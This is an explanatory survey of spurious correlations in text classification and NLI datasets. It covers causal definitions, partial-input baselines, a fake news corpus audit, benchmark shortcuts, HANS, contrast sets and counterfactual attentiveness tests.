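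A single word can be both real evidence and a source of bias. Joshi and colleagues point out that the meaning of "not" already links it to contradiction, and that hired writers strengthened this link by often negating the premise when they needed a contradiction. A model may therefore be right to use the word but still give it too much weight.

The formula for sufficiency also has a gap, because a high value does not guarantee that a model can safely rely on the feature alone. In Eisenstein's grammar, every positive review without "wasn't" reads "was delicious", and negating the verb makes each of them negative. The probability of sufficiency of "wasn't" for a negative label is therefore 1, and its spuriousness is 0. Yet a model that called every review with "wasn't" negative would be wrong about 50 of the 200 in the table. Those 50 read "wasn't awful", and the formula leaves such cases out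 because they would already be negative without the negation.

### Knowledge that the dataset does not contain

Nobody observes the label an example would have had with a different word in it. A language model can suggest replacement words, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a person must at least review the edited examples. The result also depends on which replacements people allow. Overlap looks necessary when random words replace the originals, because most replacements change the meaning. If editors used only paraphrases, such as "physician" for "doctor", overlap would fall but the label would stay the same. Joshi and colleagues consider overlap necessary, but the label may depend on the meaning of the words instead.

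Replacing human judgement with a model's own output changes what the probabilities measure. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, estimate necessity and sufficiency by switching off a trained network's internal features one at a time. A feature scores well if the network is less likely to give the training label without it. In a network that relies on "pizza", the feature for pizza could score well on most reviews. Zhou and Zhu partly compensate by giving more weight to the kinds of examples the network first got wrong, but their scores still measure how much the model relies on a feature, not whether the task justifies relying on it.

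Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data, so that developers can train for them without edited examples. The right pattern depends on whether the text causes the label, as when readers vote on a review, or the label causes the text, as when a product's category shapes what people write about it. In an experiment where the label caused the text, the penalty designed for the opposite direction made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

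Experts do not always agree on the direction of causation between text and label. Veitch and colleagues hold that in MNLI the label causes the text, because the writers were told which label to aim for. Joshi and colleagues treat the words as causing the label in the same dataset. Both choices are defensible, since the first describes how the sentences were written and the second describes how a reader decides on the label.

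Even with the right causal direction, the independence pattern proves little about individual examples. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) give an example with two fair coins, one visible and one hidden, and an outcome that is 1 when the coins differ. The outcome is 1 half the time whether the visible coin shows heads or tails, so it is statistically independent of that coin, but turning the coin over always changes the outcome. They prove that no set of independence tests can bound how often changing *Z* would alter the outcome.

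They also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that *Z* does not influence. If *Z* influences every variable, the function must always return the same answer. This is a serious obstacle when *Z* is something like a writer's mood, which may affect the whole text. It matters less when *Z* is a director's name, which an editor can replace without changing the rest of the review.

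*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to find candidate spurious factors without labels for them, using how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Developers must still inspect the candidates and use their knowledge of the field to decide which are worth removing.

### Choosing the task

Most of the 65 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed define spurious correlations by a standard other than causation. Bell and Wang drew 200 of 713 search results at random, kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 frequently cited works. Both researchers coded every paper. They found four standards, which they named relevance, generalisability, human-likeness and harmfulness. They do not consider the list exhaustive.

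Each standard leaves something for the developer to decide. Relevance depends on the choice of labels. Bell and Wang show a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, in which a person poses with a freshly caught fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the label is "tench", the name of the fish. The possible labels don't include an angler, though the picture is arguably about the catch and the pose. For generalisability, the developer has to choose which new data to consider, because no rule works on every conceivable dataset. Human-likeness is a doubtful standard for medical systems that are supposed to outperform doctors, and visual perception varies between societies.

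The standards can also conflict. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often toxic, because these groups attract so much abuse. According to Bell and Wang, this correlation is real and stable, so it passes the test of generalisability. But a filter that uses it will delete harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. This harm is an objection to using the correlation, which is also spurious under the causal definition, since adding the word "gay" to a friendly comment does not make it toxic.

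People choose the task, but once they have chosen it, they don't also get to choose whether an edit changes the correct label, so some correlations are still less acceptable than others. Eisenstein's grammar, for example, gives each review two labels, one for its sentiment and one for the food it is about. If a restaurant wants to sort reviews by dish, "pizza" determines the correct label and "delicious" should be ignored.

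The choice is easy to overlook when the recorded label only approximates the intended one. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, developers want a model to judge the quality of product reviews, but they train it on the number of readers who voted each review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" might well change the votes without changing the review's quality. Sentiment would then be a cause of the recorded label but irrelevant to the intended one.

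### Context that predicts without causing

Even when the task is settled, a feature can be good evidence for an outcome without causing it. Bell and Wang mention the tides and the brightness of the night, both of which depend on the phase of the moon. A model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well, even though shining a lamp on the sea would not change the tide.

Moving a camel onto a lawn does not turn it into a cow, so the grass behind an animal is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, just like a director's name. But in the region where camels seldom leave the desert, a classifier performs better if it uses the grass. The causal definitions correctly separate the word "not" from a director's name, but they put useful background in the same class as the name.

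Such evidence matters most when the main evidence is poor. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows in a simple model that when noise obscures the features that cause the label, a trained predictor gives weight to features that do not cause it. Similarly, the background of an image matters more when the animal is blurred. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off implying that learning a spurious correlation can improve accuracy on data like the training data. It remains unclear whether this benefit lasts when the data change.

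Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that variables that don't cause the outcome are often useful to a model when some causes are missing from the data. They call a variable informative if it is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome but still adds information about it once the other variables are known. They prove that adding such variables makes the relation between inputs and outcome more stable across settings. A model can use them as stand-ins for the missing causes.

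Their experiments on eight real datasets, with outcomes such as income, diabetes and hospital readmission, support the more modest claim that selecting causes too narrowly lowers accuracy. They are only weak evidence that plainly non-causal variables help. For a standard method based on decision trees, accuracy in new settings was 69.9% with only the clearly causal variables, 76.7% when the arguably causal ones were added, and 77.0% with all variables. For a neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from variables that might be causes.

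Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when a stand-in helps and when it does harm. In their main example an outcome *Y* has a hidden cause *H* and a visible cause *V*, and a further measurement *M* reflects both causes but influences nothing:

$$Y = H + V + \varepsilon, \qquad M = H - V + \eta$$

The two causes and the two noise terms, ε and η, are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A prediction from *V* alone leaves out *H* and ε, so its average squared error is 2. Adding *M* to *V* gives *H* + η, a noisy reading of the hidden cause. Half of this sum is the best estimate of *H*, and using it lowers the error to 1.5. If the measurement later has extra noise with variance *d*, the error of the same prediction rule becomes 1.5 + *d*/4. The non-causal variable therefore improves the prediction when *d* is below 2 and worsens it when *d* is above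 2.

Zuo and Wang's method learns from several settings when to keep such variables and when to drop them. It predicted demand for rental bicycles in Washington, D.C., from the weather with an error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for a model that always used all four weather variables. A method that accepts only relationships that are the same every day found none, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4. A model that adjusted the weight of every variable for each day did best, with an error of 30.4. On census data about income, the gains from adapting were small compared with the variation between groups of states.

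Sometimes the inputs are not enough to decide whether to use the stand-in. Suppose the variance of *M* rises by 4 in a new setting. If the measurement has become noisier, the error is 2.5 with *M* and 2 without it, so the model should drop *M*. If the hidden cause itself has become more variable, the error is 2.5 with *M* and 6 without it, so the model should keep *M*. The visible inputs *V* and *M* have the same distribution in both cases. Zuo and Wang conclude that no rule based on these inputs alone can choose correctly in both, and that choosing requires outside knowledge of which changes are likely. For a laboratory test, that could mean knowing whether the patients or the instrument changed.

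## What tests on the dataset alone show

Tests on the dataset alone can show whether a correlation is present, but deciding whether the task warrants it takes outside knowledge. The *z*-test checks one word at a time. A partial-input baseline covers much more, because a model trained on one part of the input can learn any pattern there that predicts the label, including patterns no researcher has thought of.

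### Training on half of the input

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers remove part of the input from every training and test example, train a model from scratch on the shortened training examples, and measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples. The removed part should be one the task requires. In NLI this is usually the premise, since nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both. If the dataset is sound, the model should do no better than a majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label.

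Let *s* be the part that remains and *y* the label. The highest accuracy that any model could reach from *s* alone is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_y p(y \mid s)$$

This sum equals the share of the most common label if *s* carries no information about the label. It can also equal that share when *s* carries information, if the same label is the most likely for every *s*. The test is therefore least sensitive where one label dominates. A trained model gives only a lower estimate of the sum, because a better model might give a higher one.

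In 2018 two groups published such results for NLI. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words and adjacent word pairs of the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline. On MNLI it scored between 52% and 54%, against a baseline of about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, gave a neural network only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On SNLI it reached 69.0%, about 35 points above the majority baseline. The best models with access to both sentences scored about 89% at the time, so the hypothesis-only model closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the majority baseline and the best published result.

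The network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets and matched it, exactly or nearly, on the other four. In one of those four, the majority label covers 85% of the test examples, so the result is weak evidence that the hypotheses contain no clues.

### How hired workers wrote contradictions

As a proportion of the majority baseline, the gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two of the ten datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. SNLI's instructions gave workers an example about two dogs running through a field. Gururangan and colleagues point out that its sample answers contain the words "animals" and "outdoors", leave out the number of dogs, and add the purpose "to catch a stick". The example probably gave many workers the same ideas, and all of these features later turned up as clues to the label.

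Contradictions show the pattern most clearly. In *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019) found that the phrase "nobody is" favours contradiction by 222 to 1 in SNLI. A worker who reads that a man is singing in a choir can write "nobody is singing" in a few seconds, and it is always a valid contradiction. Of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues list for contradiction, three are forms of "sleep" and four express absence ("nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty"). They add that the instructions gave workers no guidance or incentive to think of less obvious contradictions.

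Sentence length also helps predict the label. Workers often made a neutral hypothesis by adding a detail and an entailed one by removing some, so the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. The problem is how often certain words and sentence lengths occur with each label, which a person checking examples one by one will not see because each example can still be correct. For instance, "nobody is singing" does contradict the caption.

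Software, like hasty writers, can produce hypotheses that hint at their labels. In one of the ten datasets, software created hypotheses by replacing a word of the premise, and replacements that changed the meaning often broke the grammar too, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues inspected 100 hypotheses that their network had labelled correctly, 50 as entailed and 50 as not entailed. Of the entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

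### A fake news corpus that separates publishers

The same method works on any information that comes with the text. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited the ISOT corpus, one of the most widely used datasets for detecting fake news. It contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Papers on this corpus routinely report accuracies of 98% or 99%, and a simple linear classifier in the audit reached 99.1%.

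Verma then trained a classifier on the subject field alone, a topic label attached to each article, and it made no errors. Genuine articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while fake ones have one of six other subjects. Any published model that received this field could have scored 100% without using the article text.

Models given only the text could use other clues. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The dataset also contained 6,251 duplicate texts, so after an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set. The table gives F<sub>1</sub> scores for one type of classifier, logistic regression, under different conditions. F<sub>1</sub> combines the share of fake articles caught with the share of articles flagged as fake that were fake, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

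| What the classifier received | F<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Headline and text, nothing removed | 0.994 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.987 |
| Reuters tag removed | 0.989 |
| Duplicates and tag removed | 0.981 |
| As above, headline only | 0.927 |
| As above, trained on 543 articles | 0.933 |
| As above, without the 1,000 most predictive words | 0.926 |

Removing the duplicates lowered the classifier's score by less than one point, so it would have recognised nearly all of those articles without having seen them before. Verma's claim that roughly a fifth of the ordinary test score reflects memorised text is therefore too strong. The lower rows are more informative. Deleting the thousand most predictive words, which included "said", "video" and the names of weekdays, barely lowered the score, so the remaining clues must be spread across the style of the writing.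 Some fair tasks are easy to learn, so the result with 543 articles would mean little by itself. But checking whether a news story is true usually takes outside evidence, and a word-counting program is unlikely to learn to do without it from a few hundred articles.

Because no publisher in the corpus supplied both genuine and fake articles, a rule that recognises Reuters would get the same score as a rule that recognises truth. To tell the two apart, Verma took classifiers trained on the corpus and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Two linear classifiers and DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, were all less accurate than always answering "real", which scores 56.4%. Verma concedes that part of this failure may come from the change of format, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and the corpus's articles more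 than 400.

Another test used the same corpus but trained and tested the classifiers on different subjects. The best linear classifier's F<sub>1</sub> fell from 0.991 to 0.807, mostly because the new test set had a smaller share of fake articles. Restoring the original share raised the score to 0.943. DistilBERT had scored 0.999 on the random split but fell to 0.689 even after the same correction, evidently because it had learned the publishers' habits more thoroughly than the linear classifier had.

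The published scores near 99% are reproducible, but they measure how well a model separates Reuters articles from those of a particular group of other outlets. Someone might want a program for that, though a list of publishers would be more reliable. The scores are poor evidence that a model can judge whether a story is true.

### Benchmarks that models can answer without the question

Partial-input baselines have become common checks on benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. On MMMU-Pro, whose ten-option questions concern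 images, it scored 51% with neither the image nor the question. A language model wrote some of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the right answer easier to pick out without the question.

Many audits only prompt an existing model without the image or the question. This shows what the model can already answer, but not what it could learn from regularities in the benchmark if it were trained on them. Models prompted with only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of the older benchmark HellaSwag, than on the original. But when Chandak and colleagues trained their model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

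Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two effects in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score. They then compare the result with the model's score before training. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the size, number and position of things in videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video, partly because the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

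On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, training brought no gain by the same measure (34.2 before, 33.6 after). GPT-4o, a much larger model, still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that these answers come mostly from knowledge the model already had. Prompting a model without training it could not have shown whether its answers came from such knowledge or from patterns in the dataset. It also misses patterns that a model picks up only through training. Before training, the text-only model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), a benchmark whose builders had filtered out questions that models could answer without the image. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4.

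Raw counts can exaggerate a leak, because models sometimes guess correctly. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on MMStar with and without the images. The models' average accuracy was the same both times on 20.2% of the questions. When the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions, accuracy still matched on 17.0%, so only about three percentage points exceed what chance would produce. On more than half of these equal-accuracy questions, all three models were wrong with and without the image, which is little evidence that the text gave the answer away.

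Similar caution applies to *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning. When its developers removed the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four every time. Such guesses can lead developers to delete sound questions when they use blind tests to clean a benchmark. The procedure in *MIRAGE* (2026) deletes every question that any candidate model answers correctly without the image. If three models guessed independently among four options, the procedure would delete about 58% of the questions in a sound benchmark (1 − 0.75³).

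### What high and low scores leave open

A partial-input score well above chance shows that the dataset leaks the label, but not that a model given the whole input uses the leak. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) emphasise this limitation in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

Gururangan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion than this allows. They called the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and then tested models that saw both sentences. The best of these scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on annotation artifacts. They may be right, but examples without an obvious clue in the hypothesis may also be harder for other reasons. The best model also got 72.7% of the hard examples right when the hypothesis-only classifier,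 by definition, got none, so it had learned a good deal that the classifier had not.

Low scores are also easy to misread. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which every example contains its own answer, but no hypothesis-only model can find it. They made three copies of each SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. "Animals are outdoors" then appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". Because each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, a model given only the hypothesis cannot be more than one-third accurate. If the model is also given the premise, it can score 100% by copying the label from it, without drawing any inference.

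A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so they built another dataset on which both baselines fail. Each premise contains one of the code words A, C or E, each hypothesis contains B, D or F, and the pair of code words determines the label.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
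| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. In the most extreme version, the code words are the whole input, so either half alone leaves all three labels equally likely, but the two halves together determine the label. The four short reviews built from "truly", "hardly", "amazing" and "awful" have the same structure, since no single word predicts the sentiment but each pair determines it. The pair matters in the reviews because of what the words mean, whereas the code in this dataset is arbitrary, but the label counts show no sign of bias in either case.

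To look for such patterns in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of those examples, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly switched from entailment to contradiction, apparently because training captions that mention a camera often describe children smiling at it.

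Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. But it is less clearly an artifact than the code words are. People facing a camera tend to smile, so the word is weak evidence that the boy is not crying.

### When part of the input is fair evidence

Poliak and colleagues found a clearer example of real knowledge in one of their ten datasets, where many hypotheses state that something was sentient. Their network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without seeing the premises. It had learned which kinds of things have minds, knowledge that also applies outside the dataset. The researchers consider such knowledge a legitimate part of understanding language, but think examples that can be answered with it alone are a poor test of whether a model can draw a conclusion from a premise.

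Multiple-choice questions raise the same issue, because a person who knows the subject can often reject an option before reading the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-5 chose the right answer 55.7% of the time. The researchers then studied 180 explanations that three of the models wrote while choosing. One model rejected an option because rabbits eat plants and not mice, which is the kind of knowledge a science test should measure, while another chose 1.5 because it looked the "messiest".

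Models also tried to work out the missing question. Their guess matched the real question in 83% of cases when they answered correctly and in 9% when they answered wrongly. Written explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the explanations in this study passed several checks. For example, they mentioned clues that the researchers had planted among the options.

One question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Given only the options, a model chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle, so its method had depended on carelessly chosen wrong options.

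*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in an automated audit of twelve benchmarks. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if language models that see just the options can answer it but cannot infer what it asks. This criterion reduced the share of TruthfulQA questions counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The lower figure may be too low, because the audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, and a model that seems to infer a question may have memorized it.

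A model's knowledge of the world can undermine a test even when that knowledge is accurate. A model asked "How tall is the refrigerator?" can answer from the usual height of refrigerators, and a household robot with a poor view of the kitchen should do so. But if the question is meant to test whether the model can judge size from a video, a correct answer reached this way is not evidence that it can. Brown and colleagues therefore count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut, even when the pattern reflects true facts about the world. They advise designers to drop objects that barely vary in size, such as dishwashers, or to film more examples with unusual sizes.

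## What edited texts show about a trained model

A hypothesis-only baseline can show that a dataset's labels are predictable from the hypothesis alone, but a model given both the premise and the hypothesis may not use that shortcut. To test whether it does, researchers can keep the suspected shortcut in place, edit the rest of the example so that the correct label changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too.

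In an SNLI example from Srikanth and Rudinger, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." Srikanth and Rudinger kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, which makes entailment the correct label. A rule that uses only the hypothesis gives the same answer both times, so it must be wrong at least once.

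A simpler edit is enough for a feature that should not matter, such as a director's name in a film review. The tester replaces the name and checks that the answer stays the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not work for a necessary feature such as "not", because replacing it should often change the answer. The tester has to keep "not" and change the words around it instead.

### HANS and the word-overlap rule

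McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, an early diagnostic test set of this kind, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI accept any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise, and so would wrongly judge that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge".

HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause it contains, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

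The suspicion was reasonable because, in MNLI's training set, 2,158 examples support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. Even those 261 do little to discourage the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could therefore keep the overlap rule and learn an exception for negation.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. Each pair fits one of the three rules, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. They chose words that made every sentence plausible and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. They tested four models trained on MNLI. The most accurate was BERT, a language model first trained on a large body of text and then adapted to a task. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and had the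 following accuracy on HANS.

| Rule that applies to the pair | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All words occur in the premise | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete phrase or clause | 98% | 16% |

The separate columns show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. The average of these six figures is about 55%, which on its own would look like guessing.

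HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) and when it did not (77%), so the difficulty of HANS does not explain why the models' errors were so one-sided.

BERT did not always apply the overlap rule. In about half of the cases, it recognised that a premise does not imply the clause after a word like "if" or "unless". It never recognised that the premise does not imply the other clause either. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" leaves open whether the lawyer danced. A pure overlap rule would fail on both types, so BERT had learned something about conditionals, but not enough to get the second type right.

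### Contrast sets

HANS consists of artificial sentences quite unlike those in MNLI. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited real test examples instead. Researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its creators, changed each example just enough to alter the correct answer and left the rest of its wording alone, including any annotation artifacts. One dataset pairs images with true or false statements about them. A true statement about two chow dogs standing face to face became false when the editors replaced "chow dogs" with "cats".

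Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and called each group of related examples a contrast set. They counted a model as consistent on a set only if it was right about the original and every edited version. For four of the datasets, they also measured human performance by answering examples their colleagues had edited.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistent | People, original | People, edited |
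|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (support for a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On IMDb, the edits barely changed people's scores but lowered the model's by nearly ten points. On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder questions may account for almost half of the model's drop.

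The consistency figure for IMDb also shows how the model failed. Each set contains an original review and an edited one with the opposite label. The model's error rates on the two kinds of review, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, and it made at least one error on 22.2% of the pairs. If the originals were typical of the test set, it therefore hardly ever got both reviews wrong. When it got only one wrong, it gave both reviews the same label, since there are only two labels. It could have done this because it relied on the unchanged wording or because it missed a subtle edit.

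Gardner and colleagues tested a program for grammatical analysis on pairs of sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The last phrase belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. The program scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs. Guessing at random between noun and verb for each sentence would achieve 25%. They conclude that the program's choice depends mostly on the verb, the noun and the preposition, rather than on the words that follow.

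Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can only provide negative evidence. A wrong answer on an edited example shows that the model's rule fails near the original example, but the rule may still be wrong even if the model answers every edited example correctly, because nobody can try every possible edit.

### Editing the premises of SNLI

Because a model can predict SNLI's labels from the hypotheses alone, other researchers had suggested that models trained on the dataset may never learn to reason from the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger used edits to challenge this common inference. They trained two copies of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The copy that received only hypotheses labeled 70% of SNLI's test examples correctly, and the copy that received both premises and hypotheses labeled 91% correctly. The second copy must therefore use the premise at least some of the time, but it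 could still ignore the premise whenever the hypothesis is enough to predict the label.

To test this, they took only test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, because these were likely to contain a giveaway. A bag-of-words model uses the words and short phrases in both sentences but not the overall sentence structure. They then rewrote the premises to change the label, using 50 examples for each of the six possible changes. One of them wrote the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the old label or the intended one.

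Their Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three equally common labels, that means they agreed on about 85% of the examples. The table gives the accuracy of the full RoBERTa model on the edited examples.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
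| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The bag-of-words model scored 16% on the same examples, well below the 33% expected from guessing. This is partly by design, since the model had labelled many of the original examples correctly and the edits left most of their words unchanged. But the low score also shows that the edits did not add an obvious new word clue that RoBERTa could have used.

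Srikanth and Rudinger edited another 300 examples from a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, a concert's audience is sitting in the dark, and the hypothesis is that the concert takes place at night. An extra sentence saying that blackout curtains cover the windows makes this hypothesis less likely, but it would make the hypothesis that the concert takes place during the day more likely. On the unedited test examples, a model given only the extra sentence was right 65% of the time, and a model given the full text was right 82% of the time. On the edited examples, the full model scored 76% in one direction and 75% in the other, while a bag-of-words model scored 24.3%.

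These results show that a model can learn to use the premise even when the labels in its training data can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. RoBERTa correctly labeled 73% of the edited SNLI examples on average, while a rule that used only the hypothesis would have failed on nearly all of them.

These results do not rule out that the giveaways influence the model. RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited texts was still well below its 91% on ordinary examples, although uncertain labels may explain part of the difference. On some edited examples from the second task, the model remained confident in the original label, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong artifacts.

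The 42% for changes from neutral to entailment is also too low to attribute to sampling error. With 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and the next lowest figure is 76%. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain an added detail or purpose, and the model may still rely on this clue after the premise has changed. These examples may also be harder, because the new premise has to support every detail of the hypothesis. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

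A model can also use the premise and still reason incorrectly from it. The overlap rule in HANS uses the premise in every case and still gives wrong answers. Srikanth and Rudinger describe attention to the whole input as necessary but not sufficient for inference.

### Swapping in another example's premise

Srikanth and Rudinger wrote their edits by hand, which limited them to 600 examples. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used random swaps instead. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test pairs a hypothesis with the premise of another example. For instance, "The other men were shuffled around" might be paired with "The dog barked." A randomly chosen premise is usually unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label is almost always neutral.

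The test uses only examples that the model did not originally label neutral, since only those answers ought to change. If *f* is the model, *h* the hypothesis, *p* its own premise and *p′* a random one, then

$$\text{attentiveness} = P\big(f(p',h)\neq f(p,h)\ \big|\ f(p,h)\neq \text{neutral}\big)$$

A model that ignores the premise scores 0. Other tasks have their own default labels, such as "not a paraphrase" for two unrelated questions or "no answer" for a question about an unrelated passage.

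Because the test depends on these default labels, Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples from each dataset by hand. The swap made the original answer incorrect in all 50 examples from each of six datasets, and in 92% to 98% of the examples from the other four. They excluded SNLI because neutral was correct in only 70% of its swapped pairs. SNLI's captions mostly describe people, and its pairs are labeled as if two sentences about "a man" refer to the same man, so a random caption often contradicts the hypothesis.

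The ten remaining datasets gave very different results. The table covers the five that consist of sentence pairs. Its third column shows how well a model could do when trained on only one sentence from each pair.

| Dataset | Most common label | Best score from one sentence | Attentiveness of full models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97.0–100% |
| MNLI (inference) | 35.4% | 61.7% | 46.9–81.8% |
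| WANLI (inference) | 48.3% | 55.7% | 97.8–99.8% |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 63.2% | 78.8% | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 55.8% | 58.6% | 78.7–100% |

The lowest figure for MNLI comes from a weak model that got 60.9% of ordinary examples right. But DeBERTa-large, which got 91.3% right, kept its original answer after almost a third of the swaps. On QQP, a single question also helps to predict the label, yet the full models changed nearly all their answers. A strong partial-input baseline is therefore a poor guide to how the full model behaves.

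Models that answer questions about images changed their answers after about 90% of question swaps but only about 65% of image swaps. The paper describes the models as more attentive to images, but its figures show the opposite. Some of the unchanged answers were legitimate, because a yes-or-no question can have the same answer for two different images.

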